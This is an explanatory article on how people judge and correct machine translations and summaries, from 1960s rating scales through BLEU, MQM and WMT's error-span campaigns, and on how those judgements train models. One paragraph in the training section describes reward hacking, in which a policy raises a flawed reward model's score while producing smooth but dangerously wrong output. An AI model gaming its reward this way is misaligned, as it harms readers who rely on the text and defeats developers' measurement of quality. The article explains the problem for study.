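# Human evaluation and correction of machine translations and summaries, and its use in training

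## What reviewers judge and how judgements can train a model

Two competent translators rarely translate a sentence the same way, and two competent editors rarely write the same summary, so a computer cannot mark machine translations or summaries against a single correct answer. Since the 1960s, researchers have asked people to judge them instead. These reviewers have been linguists, professional translators, students, volunteers and, later, workers hired online. Increasingly, researchers also use the judgements to train the systems.

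### Accuracy, fluency and contextual fit

An invented German medicine leaflet includes the line *Nehmen Sie die Tablette nicht auf nüchternen Magen ein.* A good English version is "Do not take the tablet on an empty stomach." One system might produce "Take the tablet on an empty stomach", which reads perfectly but gives the patient the opposite instruction. Another might produce "Take you the tablet not on empty stomach in", which is barely English but would not harm anyone.

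The smooth version fails on accuracy, which is how faithfully an output carries the meaning of its source, with nothing changed, added or wrongly left out. (Older translation studies call this adequacy or fidelity.) The garbled version fails on fluency, which is how grammatical and natural an output reads in its own language. A version can be accurate and fluent but still lack contextual fit, which is how well its terms, pronouns, tone and level of formality suit the surrounding document, the reader and the purpose. For example, "Don't pop the pill before you've had a bite" is too informal for a leaflet. Reviewers often need the neighbouring sentences to judge contextual fit. If the leaflet's next sentence is *Sie ist sehr klein*, the English could be "She is very small" or "It is very small", and a reviewer who sees only that sentence can't tell which is right.

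Reviewers judge summaries on the same qualities. Suppose a news item reports that the council has voted to close the Mill Street library in June because it cannot afford £400,000 of repairs, and that a mobile library will visit the street twice a week. "The council will close the Mill Street library in June for £400,000 of repairs" is fluent but inaccurate, because it implies that the library will reopen after the repairs. "Mill Street library, June, council closes, repairs too dear, mobile one comes instead" is accurate but clumsy. Fit depends on the reader. Borrowers need the summary to mention the mobile library, while the finance committee needs it to mention the £400,000.

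Reviewers judge omissions differently in translations and summaries. A translator has to convey everything in the source, so a missing "not" or a missing sentence is an error whatever the reason. A summary has to leave out most of the source, so an omission is an error only if the reader needed the missing point, and reviewers can reasonably disagree about what a reader needs. Reviewers of summaries therefore judge both whether each statement is true to the source and whether the writer chose the right points to include. Adding something that isn't in the source is an error in both translations and summaries.

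### From described scales to a slider

The early rating scales came out of a review of machine translation for the US government by the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (Carroll, 1966), an appendix to the committee's 1966 report, describes a trial run by the psychologist John B. Carroll. He had 36 raters each score 144 sentences from six English translations of a Russian book, three by people and three by machines. Half the raters were Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian, and half could read scientific Russian. No rater saw two translations of the same sentence.

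Raters scored intelligibility from 1 to 9, and each point had its own description. Point 5 began "The general idea is intelligible only after considerable study". To measure fidelity, Carroll had raters read the translation and then the original, or a careful English version of it if they didn't know Russian. They scored from 0 to 9 how much new information the original added, so a high score meant a poor translation. Among the raters who didn't know Russian, the human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36 for intelligibility and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. Some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human-translated ones, so Carroll advised rating a large sample with at least three or four raters.

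He also found that average scores for intelligibility and fidelity ranked the translations almost identically. This is unsurprising, because those machines tended to get grammar and meaning wrong together, but it is weak evidence that the two scores would agree for a system whose grammar is faultless.

*The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes how the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funded American machine translation research in the 1990s, evaluated machine translations. A panel of professional translators first graded the 1992 outputs on an adapted version of a government scale for human translators. The organisers could hardly find enough specialists willing to give up a week or more, and the panel struggled to reach consensus. ARPA replaced the panel with English speakers who did not need to know a foreign language. To assess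 adequacy, they read a professional translation divided into fragments, usually shorter than a sentence, and judged how much of each fragment they could find in the machine translation. To assess fluency, they judged each sentence of the machine translation without seeing the professional one. In January 1994, thirty evaluators made an average of 769 judgements each in a single day.

A professional translation used for comparison is called a reference, and the sentence or paragraph that a reviewer scores is called a segment. By the 2000s, the standard version of the ARPA scheme used two five-point scales. The adequacy scale measured how much of the reference's meaning the translation conveyed, from "None" to "All", and the fluency scale ran from "Incomprehensible" to "Flawless English".

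Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested whether two people using such scales give the same answer. They did this at WMT, an annual contest between translation systems, where more than 100 people made over 81,000 judgements. The organisers showed each judge a tenth of the items twice and drew 40% from a pool that all judges shared. This let them measure annotator agreement, which is how closely two reviewers, or one reviewer on two occasions, judge the same output.

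Agreement between judges is usually measured with kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance. Two judges gave a translation the same fluency score 40% of the time, while random scoring on a five-point scale would produce 20% agreement. Their agreement was therefore 20 percentage points above chance out of a possible 80, which gives a kappa of 0.25. For adequacy, kappa was 0.23. Judges who scored the same translations again were more consistent with themselves, with a kappa of 0.54 for fluency and 0.47 for adequacy, but still not very consistent. They had not been told how many grammatical errors separate a 3 from a 4, and many made up their own rules.

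When judges instead ranked up to five translations of one sentence from best to worst, kappa rose to 0.37 and the time per sentence fell from 26 seconds to 20. Part of the rise in kappa occurred because ranking requires less detail than scoring. When Callison-Burch and colleagues converted the old scores into rankings, kappa for adequacy rose to 0.31. WMT nevertheless adopted ranking, and agreement stayed poor, with kappas between 0.26 and 0.40 from 2011 to 2014.

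Those later figures appear in *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, where Graham, Baldwin and colleagues argue for another method, direct assessment. They object that ranking doesn't record how much better one translation is than another. In direct assessment, a worker sees one translation at a time and moves an unnumbered slider with 100 positions to show how far they agree that it expresses the meaning of the reference. Workers rate fluency in a separate batch, without seeing the reference. Because some workers score more harshly than others, the researchers rescale each person's scores to the same average and spread before combining them.

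Their quality check compares each worker's scores with one another, not with other workers' scores. Each batch of 100 contains ten exact repeats and ten translations that a program has damaged, hidden at least 40 items away from the intact versions. The program deletes words in the batches about meaning, and copies two words to another place in the sentence in those about fluency. Workers pass if they mark the damaged versions down by clearly more than their scores vary on the repeats. Only 192 of 543 batches on the adequacy of Spanish-to-English translations came from workers who passed, compared with 204 of 278 for English to Spanish. With the other batches removed, the method ranked the systems in line with WMT's original 2012 evaluation and found statistically significant differences between more of them, at a cost of about $40 per system. According to Machine Translate's *Human evaluation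 metrics*, a page on a community website, WMT began using average scores and their rescaled versions as its main results in 2017.

However, workers can be consistent without being correct. A worker who always overlooks the same subtle mistranslation passes the consistency test, and one who compares the output only with a reference can be misled by any mistake in it. Workers who see one sentence per screen also lack most of the context they need to judge whether it fits the surrounding text. Later schemes addressed some of these problems by having professionals mark individual errors. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), for example, the score is a count of errors weighted by type and severity.

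### Counting shared words

Human evaluation is slow, and developers who change a system daily want results the same day. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM, 2002) introduced a program that scores translations automatically by comparing them with reference translations. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it calculates the share of those in the output that also occur in a reference. A word counts only as often as it appears in a reference. Without that cap, "the the the the the the the" would get full marks for single words against "The cat is on the mat"; with it, the share is two sevenths. The program combines the four shares so that a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero, and it lowers the score of output that is too short. Scores range from 0 to 1, but good translations can score well below 1. In the IBM trial, two human translators scored 0.19 and 0.26,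 and three commercial systems scored between 0.05 and 0.09.

ROUGE, the counterpart for summaries, mostly compares in the opposite direction, measuring how much of a human-written summary's wording appears in the machine's.

In the leaflet example, the reference is "Do not take the tablet on an empty stomach". The dangerous translation "Take the tablet on an empty stomach" scores about 0.75, because every run of words matches and it loses only a little for length. "Eat something before you take the tablet" is safe and has the right meaning, but it scores 0 because it shares no run of four words with the reference. Word overlap measures resemblance to one person's phrasing, and one small word can reverse a meaning. ROUGE has the same weakness, and it also gives lower scores to summaries that select different but equally sound facts from those in the reference.

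Papineni and colleagues knew that their metric would misjudge some single sentences. A system that writes "East Asian economy" loses points if every reference has "economy of East Asia", but they argued that such accidents cancel out over a whole test set with several references. That may be true of chance differences in wording, but a consistent difference between kinds of system does not cancel out. One such difference appeared in the 2007 contest, where SYSTRAN, a company whose system used hand-written rules, took 32% of the first places in the human evaluation but 2% of those awarded by the automatic metrics. Researchers have since trained models on human judgements to predict the score a reviewer would give, and these learned metrics track people's opinions much better than counts of shared words.

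### What a reviewer can supply

Reviewers can give feedback in several forms besides a score from 0 to 100. The table lists the main forms, each with an example for the faulty line "Take the tablet on an empty stomach".

| Form | Example | What it offers and lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 out of 100 | Simple to use in training, but people struggle to separate outputs of similar quality |
| Comparison | "The garbled version is better than this one" | Easier to give than a score, but silent on how much better, and why |
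| Marked error | "Take": major accuracy error, negation missing | Locates the fault, but usually calls for a trained reviewer |
| Correction | "Do not take the tablet on an empty stomach" | Supplies the right text, but leaves the seriousness of the fault unstated |
| Comment | "The German forbids this and the English recommends it" | Explains the fault, but needs a further step before a training program can use it |

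A reviewer can also give separate scores for qualities such as fluency and relevance. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey of human feedback in text generation, describes a trade-off between simple feedback, which is easier to collect and use, and richer feedback, which gives developers more of the information they need. It suggests that researchers training models have favoured comparisons because they need large amounts of feedback and comparisons are easy to gather. It also listed MQM's marked errors among the forms of feedback that nobody had yet fully used to improve a model.

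### Putting judgements to use

The least invasive use of judgements does not change the model. In best-of-n selection, a system generates, say, sixteen translations of a sentence, a scorer rates them all, and the user sees the one with the highest rating. People could not rate the translations of every sentence that millions of users submit, so in practice the scorer is a program. The system has to generate sixteen translations to deliver one, and it cannot deliver a translation that the model never produces.

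Supervised fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on good examples. Each example pairs a source with an output worth imitating, and the training makes the words of that output more probable given that source. The examples can be references, outputs that reviewers rated highly, or post-edits, which are machine outputs that a person has corrected. Developers discard outputs that reviewers disliked, so the model learns nothing from them.

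Training a scorer uses the bad outputs too. The developers show it a source and an output, it returns a number, and they adjust it until its numbers come close to the reviewers' scores. If the reviewers gave comparisons, the developers adjust it to score the preferred output above the rejected one. Once trained, the scorer can rate new outputs at very little cost. It can serve as a learned metric, as the judge in best-of-n selection, or as a reward model, which supplies the reward in reinforcement learning.

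In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes its own outputs. Each output receives a reward, and over many rounds the training makes outputs with high rewards more probable and those with low rewards less probable. The policy needs no text to copy, which matters when reviewers can recognise a good summary more easily than they can write one. Human scores can be used directly as the reward, but training needs so many that developers usually use a reward model instead, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They generally fine-tune the policy on human examples first, which *Bridging the Gap* reports works better than starting reinforcement learning straight after general training.

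The reward model is only a stand-in, and its errors can mislead training. Suppose it gives high scores to smooth English and often fails to penalise a missing "not". Training will then push the policy towards leaflets that are smooth but dangerous, and the reward will rise. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy strays far from the model it started as, which limits the damage but does not correct the reward model. The problem also arises without reinforcement learning. The survey cites experiments by Gao and colleagues (2022) in which using a reward model to select outputs went wrong about as much as training against it, and a larger generating model helped little. The more candidates there are to select from, the more likely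 it is that one of them is bad in a way the reward model cannot detect.

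## Professional translators marking errors: Google's 2021 study

A scorer trained on people's judgements is unlikely to learn a distinction that those people don't make. By 2018, some machine translations were so good that researchers disagreed about whether the usual judges could still tell them from professional translations.

### The 2018 claim of human parity

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue et al., 2018) that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. They defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for a system's translations of a test set and their scores for human translations of the same sentences. Bilingual crowd workers scored the translations by direct assessment, the slider method, but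 compared each English sentence with the Chinese source instead of a reference translation. They did not see the surrounding sentences. The researchers cautioned that parity did not mean the system made no mistakes, and that the result might not hold for other languages or kinds of text.

Such a test may find no difference because the translations are equally good, or because the judges can't see how they differ. Microsoft published its data, and two other groups used it to find out which explanation was right.

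Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that the missing context was the cause. They hired professional translators with at least three years' experience and asked them to choose between the human and the machine version, with ties allowed. Four judged accuracy with the Chinese source, and four judged the fluency of the English alone. When the accuracy judges saw single sentences, they showed no significant preference, choosing the human version in 86 of the 189 judgements that were not ties. When they saw whole articles, they chose it in 104 of 178, a significant majority. The fluency judges preferred the human version in both conditions, by 106 to 66 for sentences and 99 to 44 for articles.

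One six-sentence article was about an app that the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The system, which translated each sentence separately, called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A judge who sees only one sentence at a time can't notice this inconsistency. The experiment was small and its judges often disagreed, with kappas between 0.13 and 0.32. But the professionals' accuracy judgements on single sentences matched Microsoft's result, so their expertise alone does not explain why the result changed for whole articles.

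Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that half of the test set's 2,001 Chinese sentences were translations from English, commissioned by WMT's organisers. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. They had two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers rank the human, Microsoft and Google translations of 503 sentences, shown in order with the neighbouring sentences visible. The human translations clearly ranked highest when the source was originally Chinese. When it was originally English, Microsoft's ranked slightly higher than the human ones, but not significantly.

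On the originally Chinese sentences, the professionals rated the human translation well above Microsoft's, by 2.25 to 1.20 on a scale derived from the rankings. The researchers' scores were 1.32 and 0.94, which was not a significant difference. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa of 0.25 against 0.13. Toral and colleagues had expected this, because in an earlier project covering 11 languages, crowd workers had scored machine translations more generously than professionals did and corrected very little in them. They also found errors such as "Take a look of the astounding architecture" in the supposedly professional human translations, and suspected that inexperienced translators had written them or had edited machine output. Weak human translations make parity easier to reach. They acknowledged that their own conclusions were limited because the study had five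 judges and covered one language direction.

Some members of both groups later collaborated on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They pointed out that the studies supporting the use of crowd workers had tested older systems, so the findings might not apply to better ones.

### Marking and weighing errors

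Freitag, Foster and colleagues at Google then tried to settle how people should judge good machine translations, using far more data. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), they argued that anyone who scores a translation is already noticing and weighing its faults, often hastily. If reviewers list the faults instead, researchers can weight them openly and adjust the weights for different purposes. For the list, they adapted MQM, a general framework that two EU projects had developed. MQM lists error types, and users choose the ones that suit their task.

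In Google's version, a professional translator works as follows:

1. The translator opens a document with each source segment beside its translation, and works through it in order. They can go back and revise. Something that looks odd by itself but suits the document is not an error, and something acceptable elsewhere but wrong in this document is.
2. They highlight each error as narrowly as possible, so two mistranslated words count as two errors. If something is missing from the translation, they can highlight it in the source.
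3. They choose a category. *Accuracy* covers additions, omissions, mistranslations and text left untranslated. *Fluency* covers punctuation, spelling, grammar, wrong level of formality, inconsistency and garbled characters. There are further categories for terminology, awkward style, and local conventions for things like dates and currency.
4. They choose a severity. A *major* error may confuse or mislead the reader, either because it changes the meaning significantly or because it sits in a prominent place. A *minor* error is noticeable but doesn't mislead. *Neutral* is for the reviewer's own preferences.
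5. They mark at most five errors per segment, choosing the worst if there are more. If the segment is too garbled for them to separate its errors, they mark all of it as a single "non-translation".

A program then adds up the points for each segment, so a higher score means a worse translation.

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Non-translation | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
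| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral remark | 0 |

Suppose the medicine leaflet continues *Bewahren Sie die Tabletten im Kühlschrank auf, und nehmen Sie jeden Morgen eine ein*, meaning "Keep the tablets in the fridge, and take one every morning". A system translates this as "Keep the tablets in the freezer , and takes one every mornings." A translator marks "freezer" as a major mistranslation (5 points), "takes" and "mornings" as minor grammar errors (1 point each), and the space before the comma as a minor punctuation error (0.1 points). The total is 7.1 points.

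Three translators marked each segment in Google's study, and the segment's score was the average of their totals. If a second translator considered "freezer" a minor error, that translator's total would be 3.1. If a third overlooked the comma, the third total would be 7.0. The average would be about 5.7, and nearly all the disagreement would come from how serious each translator considered the "freezer" error.

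The weights can give a dangerous error almost the same penalty as a few harmless ones. In the leaflet, "Take the tablet on an empty stomach" gets a 5-point penalty for the missing "not", while the harmless "Take you the tablet not on empty stomach in" might get 4 points for four minor grammar errors. The original MQM standard also has a *critical* severity level, and suggests weights of 1, 10 and 100 for minor, major and critical errors. Freitag and colleagues left out the critical level because they wanted a scheme for general translation, and what counts as critical depends on how people will use the text. Anyone evaluating leaflets would have good reason to restore it.

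### What changed when professionals judged

The team used news texts from WMT's 2020 contest, with 1,418 segments to translate from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. They collected ten translations of each text, of which three were by humans for German and two for English. Six professional translators per language pair marked the errors. Each translator who took a document marked all ten versions of it, in random order and without knowing where each came from. Google released the more than 100,000 marked segments, and developers have since used them to train metrics and reward models.

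For comparison, the team had six other professionals per language pair and a group of crowd workers score the same versions from 0 to 6. They also had the contest's own ratings, which came from a mix of researchers and translators for German and from crowd workers for English. The table shows the results for some of the versions.

| Version | Contest rank | Crowd rank (0–6 scale) | Professional rank (0–6 scale) | MQM points per segment |
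|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English to German** | | | | |
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Human P (a paraphrase) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.02 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2.25 |
| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 2.99 |
| **Chinese to English** | | | | |
| Human A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 3.43 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5.03 |
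| DiDi NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 5.48 |
| Online-B | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5.85 |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. In the contest's ratings, the one human translation from Chinese came last of nine, and the contest's order for that language pair correlated negatively with the MQM order. Linguists had produced the translation called Human P by rewording an existing translation as freely as they could, and it came last in the contest but third with the professionals. Freitag and colleagues concluded that less expert judges favour literal translations, which are easier to check against the source.

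The contest's judges were different people from those who did the MQM marking and used a different scale, and for Chinese they compared the output with a human reference instead of the source. Both groups could see the documents for context. Comparing the crowd workers and professionals who used the 0–6 scale better isolates the effect of who the judges were, because both groups used the same method. The crowd workers' average scores for the ten German versions all lay between 4.85 and 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. For Chinese, the crowd workers ranked a machine translation first.

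Expertise therefore accounts for most of the change in ranking. Replacing the professionals' 0–6 scale with MQM barely changed their rankings, and the team thought the simpler scale was good enough for a contest. MQM was better at distinguishing systems of similar quality, and it also showed what kinds of errors the machines made. In translations into German, the machines received more than four times as many penalty points for mistranslation as the human translators. The human translators were worse only for additions, perhaps because they added words to help the reader.

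The points cannot be compared between language pairs. The better human translation from Chinese scored 3.43, which is worse than the weakest machine translation into German. Chinese to English is probably harder, as the team believed, but a different group of translators also marked it. They rated 47% of the errors they found as major, compared with 12% for German.

### Metrics against less expert judges

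The contest had also invited researchers to submit automatic metrics, and Freitag and colleagues checked these against the new MQM ranking of the machines. They used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair and runs from 1 (every pair in the same order) to −1 (every pair reversed). Almost all the metrics came closer to the MQM ranking than the contest's human ratings did. On average, tau was 0.64 for German and 0.44 for Chinese.

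This is a poor result for the human ratings, but it doesn't show that the metrics are reliable. The rankings covered only seven systems for German and eight for Chinese, so a few swapped places change the figure a lot. When the team added human translations, average tau fell to 0.12 and 0.16, because the metrics' scores did not reflect the higher quality of those translations. For single segments, average tau was below 0.3 even without the human translations. Developers could use such a metric to choose between two systems, but its score for one sentence would be an unreliable reward in training.

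### Agreement, weights and cost

Agreement on MQM is hard to measure because two translators can mark different numbers of errors in different places. Freitag and colleagues compared only each translator's total score for a segment. They sorted these scores into seven bands, starting with exactly 0, above 0 up to 5, and above 5 up to 10, and checked how well pairs of translators matched. Average agreement was 0.58 for German and 0.41 for Chinese, compared with 0.30 and 0.17 for the professionals who used the 0–6 scale.

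That is a clear improvement, but the bands are wide. If one translator marks only a misplaced space (0.1) and another marks only a reversed meaning (5), both totals fall into the same band and the pair counts as agreeing. Agreement on this measure is therefore no direct evidence that translators highlight the same words or choose the same severity. The length of a highlighted stretch doesn't affect its points, so small differences in where it begins and ends don't change the total. But a translator who highlights a faulty phrase as one major error gives it 5 points, while one who highlights two wrong words inside it as separate major errors gives it 10.

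Translators also differ in strictness. For Chinese, the strictest averaged 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient 3.50. Part of that gap may come from the documents, since each translator marked only half of them, but the whole gap is more than three times the one between the best and worst machine translation systems. If the strict translator had marked one system and the lenient translator another, the difference in scores would have reflected the translators' strictness more than the systems' quality.

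The remedy is to have the same person mark every system's version of a document, so that their strictness affects all the systems alike. Google's 2021 design did this, and Freitag and colleagues reported in the preprint that it makes comparisons between systems more accurate. WMT's evaluation of metrics adopted a version called pseudo-side-by-side assignment, which Freitag, Mathur and colleagues describe in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (2024). This method can't cancel out every difference between markers. One of the German translators hardly ever used the "awkward style" category, which would help a system with awkward output however the organisers shared out the documents. In the 2024 evaluation, only one person marked each segment, so their marks couldn't be averaged with anyone else's.

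The weights are partly arbitrary. The team fixed a minor error at 1 point and tried values from 1 to 10 for a major one. For each combination, they drew 10,000 new test sets at random from the original segments and counted how often the systems kept exactly the same ranking. The chosen weights preserved the ranking 39% of the time for German and 28% for Chinese, compared with 33% and 21% when a major error counted for 10 points. The team also preferred the chosen weights because they matched the ranking from the professionals' 0–6 scores, so the later agreement between those two methods is not entirely independent.

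This procedure finds weights that give a stable ranking, but it doesn't measure how much each error harms a reader. Even the best weights usually failed to reproduce the full order, so the relative positions of closely matched machines mean little. The human translations' lead is much more reliable. Based on the published totals, every human translation would still rank ahead of every machine if a major error counted for 1 point instead of 5.

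MQM marking cost three times as much as 0–6 rating, which cost about the same whether professionals or crowd workers did it. According to the MQM guidelines, having three translators mark a segment costs roughly a dollar, though the price varies widely. At that rate, marking one system's German output would cost about $1,400, while Graham and colleagues had paid crowd workers about $40 per system.

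Organisers can save money by collecting fewer ratings. In a simulation in the preprint, Freitag and colleagues estimated that 951 ratings per system would be enough to get close to the full German ranking, with an expected tau of 0.9. Taking three consecutive sentences from many documents worked better than taking longer passages from a few. For Chinese, the estimate was 3,720 ratings, more than the number of segments in the test set. Organisers can also save money by simplifying the task, as in Error Span Annotation (ESA), which drops the error categories.

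### Can language models do the marking?

A language model that marked errors as professionals do would remove most of the cost. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four models marked errors in 225 test questions that the commercial system DeepL had translated from English into nine languages. Professional translators or linguists, one for each language, had marked the errors using a simplified form of MQM. A model's mark counted as correct if its overlap with a professional's mark covered at least 80% of the shorter mark.

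The best of the four models, GPT-5.2, found 44% of the professionals' error spans. Its F1 score, which also reflects how many of its marks were correct, was 0.55 out of 1 and ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 depending on the language. The other three scored between 0.13 and 0.23. xCOMET-XXL, a learned metric that highlights errors as well as scoring them, scored 0.28.

Some mismatches were about where an error began and ended, and others were about whether there was an error at all. For example, one English question said "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German translation repeated the mistake. A marker who counts this as a translation error is marking a fault in the source. Thellmann and colleagues also noticed that GPT-5.2 missed some subtle changes of meaning, the kind of error developers would want a professional to catch.

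An F1 of 0.55 is hard to interpret without knowing how well a second professional would have done, and the study had only one per language. GPT-5.2 is close to human performance on this task if two professionals would also have matched on only about half their marks, but far behind if they would have matched on nearly all of them.

### When machines make fewer errors than the human translator

The clear human lead of 2020 had disappeared by WMT's 2024 evaluation, which used the same weights. A machine had the fewest error points in each of the three language pairs. From English into German, GPT-4 and a system from the company Dubformer scored 1.58, while the human translations scored 1.84 and 2.12. For Spanish, GPT-4 scored 0.12 and the human translation 0.55. From Japanese into Chinese, Claude 3.5 scored 1.22 and the human translation 1.32.

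A mistake in the set-up partly explains this. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* acknowledges that reviewers checked the German and Spanish translations of spoken material against an automatic transcript that contained errors. They therefore penalised human translators for being faithful to what the speakers had said. Reviewers of the Japanese translations had a corrected transcript, and the human translation was only narrowly behind in that language.

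Even without the speech, however, the human translations don't regain the lead in German. At least one machine beat the better human translation on each of news, social media posts and literature. Claude 3.5 had the fewest points on news, Dubformer's machine on social media and GPT-4 on literature. With 17 machines competing, luck could easily put one ahead on a small sample, and the literature sample had only 27 segments.

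Scores this low also mean that MQM is counting very few errors. GPT-4's score of 0.12 points in Spanish amounts to one minor error in about every eight segments. A single major error that a reviewer overlooked or marked too harshly would count for as much as all the errors in about forty segments.

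## Annual human evaluation at the Conference on Machine Translation

MQM takes too much expert time for an evaluation as large as WMT's. WMT began as a workshop in 2006 and became the Conference on Machine Translation ten years later. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the human evaluation of 16 language pairs in 2025, with a target of 18 systems in each. The organisers used MQM for two pairs, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese. For the other 14 they used Error Span Annotation (ESA), which WMT had introduced the year before. Annotators using ESA mark errors as they do in MQM, but without the categories and fixed weights.

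### Marking errors before scoring

An ESA reviewer works as follows:

1. The reviewer reads the segments of a source document beside one system's translation of them. If the source is speech, they watch the video. If it is a social media post, they also see a screenshot.
2. They click on the start and end of each error. The highlight only has to cover the general area. If the translation leaves something out, they highlight a "missing" tag.
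3. They label the error minor or major. A minor error is a point of style, grammar or word choice that could be better. A major error changes the meaning significantly or makes the text hard to understand.
4. They score the whole segment from 0 to 100 with a slider. The guidelines describe 0 as broken or nonsense, 33 as flawed, 66 as good with small issues, and 100 as perfect.

The organisers rank the systems only by these scores, not by the marked errors. The marking is meant to make reviewers look for faults before they choose a score. Kocmi and colleagues expect this to give more robust scores than direct assessment, which uses only a slider. Developers can also use the marks to test programs that detect errors.

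The leaflet translation that told patients to keep their tablets in the freezer had four marked faults, which MQM's fixed weights converted into 7.1 penalty points. An ESA reviewer marks the same faults but chooses the score, which might be 60 because a patient could follow the leaflet, or 15 because frozen tablets may not work. Reviewers can therefore penalise a dangerous error heavily, but they have to decide for themselves what each number means, as with the older rating scales.

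ESA is also faster than MQM. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) cites median times of 34 seconds per segment for ESA and 49 for MQM. WMT collected about 106,000 ESA judgements in 2025, so at those speeds ESA would have saved roughly 440 hours. ESA reviewers also need less training because they don't have to choose between dozens of error types.

### The 2025 campaign

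Good systems make few errors on easy texts, so the organisers looked for hard ones. They used a model that predicts translation quality from the source text alone to pick out the most difficult news articles, social media posts and video clips, and then removed any that were merely garbled. Reviewers judged only the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most, because judging a paragraph that every system translates in nearly the same way adds little to the ranking. Since the texts were chosen this way, the systems probably perform worse on them than on everyday texts.

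There were 60 systems, including 24 language models and online services that the organisers had added. The organisers used automatic metrics to choose which systems people would judge. For each language pair, they took the eight highest-scoring smaller, openly available systems, then filled the remaining places with the highest-scoring systems that were left. The automatic and human rankings sometimes differed sharply, so an error in the metrics could have kept a good system out of the human evaluation.

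The reviewers' backgrounds varied by language. Microsoft supplied professional translators and linguists for Japanese and Chinese. Charles University in Prague used linguists, researchers and students for the pairs involving Czech. For six languages, including Russian, Ukrainian and Maasai, Toloka AI supplied bilingual speakers who had done well on its crowd-work platform. Each batch of work took a reviewer about an hour and contained one kind of text, with translations from several systems. Every segment received two judgements.

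In 2025 the organisers dropped the checks that earlier campaigns had used to catch careless reviewers, because they were expensive and unreliable. Instead, every reviewer for a language pair completed the same control batch once, which let the organisers compare the reviewers' strictness. For the 12 pairs with an agreement figure, the correlation between reviewers' scores on this batch ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, where 1 is perfect correlation. It was only 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese, which had about 40 reviewers each. These figures are hard to compare between languages, because scores correlate more easily when a batch contains both terrible and excellent translations.

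Average time per segment was shortest for English to Ukrainian, at 23 seconds, and longest for English to Italian, at 101 seconds. Kocmi and colleagues found that neither speed nor the number of marked errors predicted agreement. The correlation between the Ukrainian reviewers was 0.64, well above that for the Japanese and Chinese reviewers. But they spent only 0.3 seconds per source word, or about 200 words a minute, including the time to read the translation and mark its errors. Reviewers who skim a text can agree because they overlook the same errors.

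Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, beating the other models in 14 language pairs. The professional human translation was in the top group in only six of 15 pairs. A group consists of translations that reviewers' scores could not reliably separate. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the human translation was in the top group in seven of 11 pairs in 2024.

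The 2025 results varied greatly by language. The human translation into Icelandic scored 20 points higher than Gemini's, and the one into Japanese was alone in the top group, but the Russian one was in the third group and the Serbian one in the fourth. Several agencies produced the human translations, so a low position may reflect the agency's work as much as the quality of the machines. The best system for Maasai averaged 11.5 out of 100. Even very strict reviewers would be unlikely to score usable translations that low, although the Maasai reviewers also agreed with each other less than the reviewers for any other language did.

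Speech was the hardest to translate, probably because most systems worked from automatic transcripts with mistakes in them. Literature surprisingly got the highest scores, partly because the organisers had too few stories to select the difficult ones. Kocmi and colleagues also suggest that reviewers who are looking for errors may give a high score to a translation that has none, even if it loses the author's voice.

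### Spending judgements on the strongest systems

In 2025, the organisers collected roughly as many judgements of the weakest system in a language pair as of the strongest, although far fewer are needed to show that a system is weak. WMT (2026) announced that in 2026 people would judge every system except obviously broken ones, with no preliminary cut by automatic metrics. To make this affordable, the organisers would use a mechanism that "gradually samples weaker systems less and less". They are due to report the results in Budapest in November 2026. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* gives their paper the subtitle *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*.

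*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions of this method, called dynamic sampling. In one of the simplest, reviewers first judge the same five segments from every system. A program then ranks the systems by their average scores so far and draws one at random, with probability proportional to 1 divided by its rank. A reviewer judges that system's translation of the next segment on the list, the program updates the ranking, and the cycle repeats until the money runs out.

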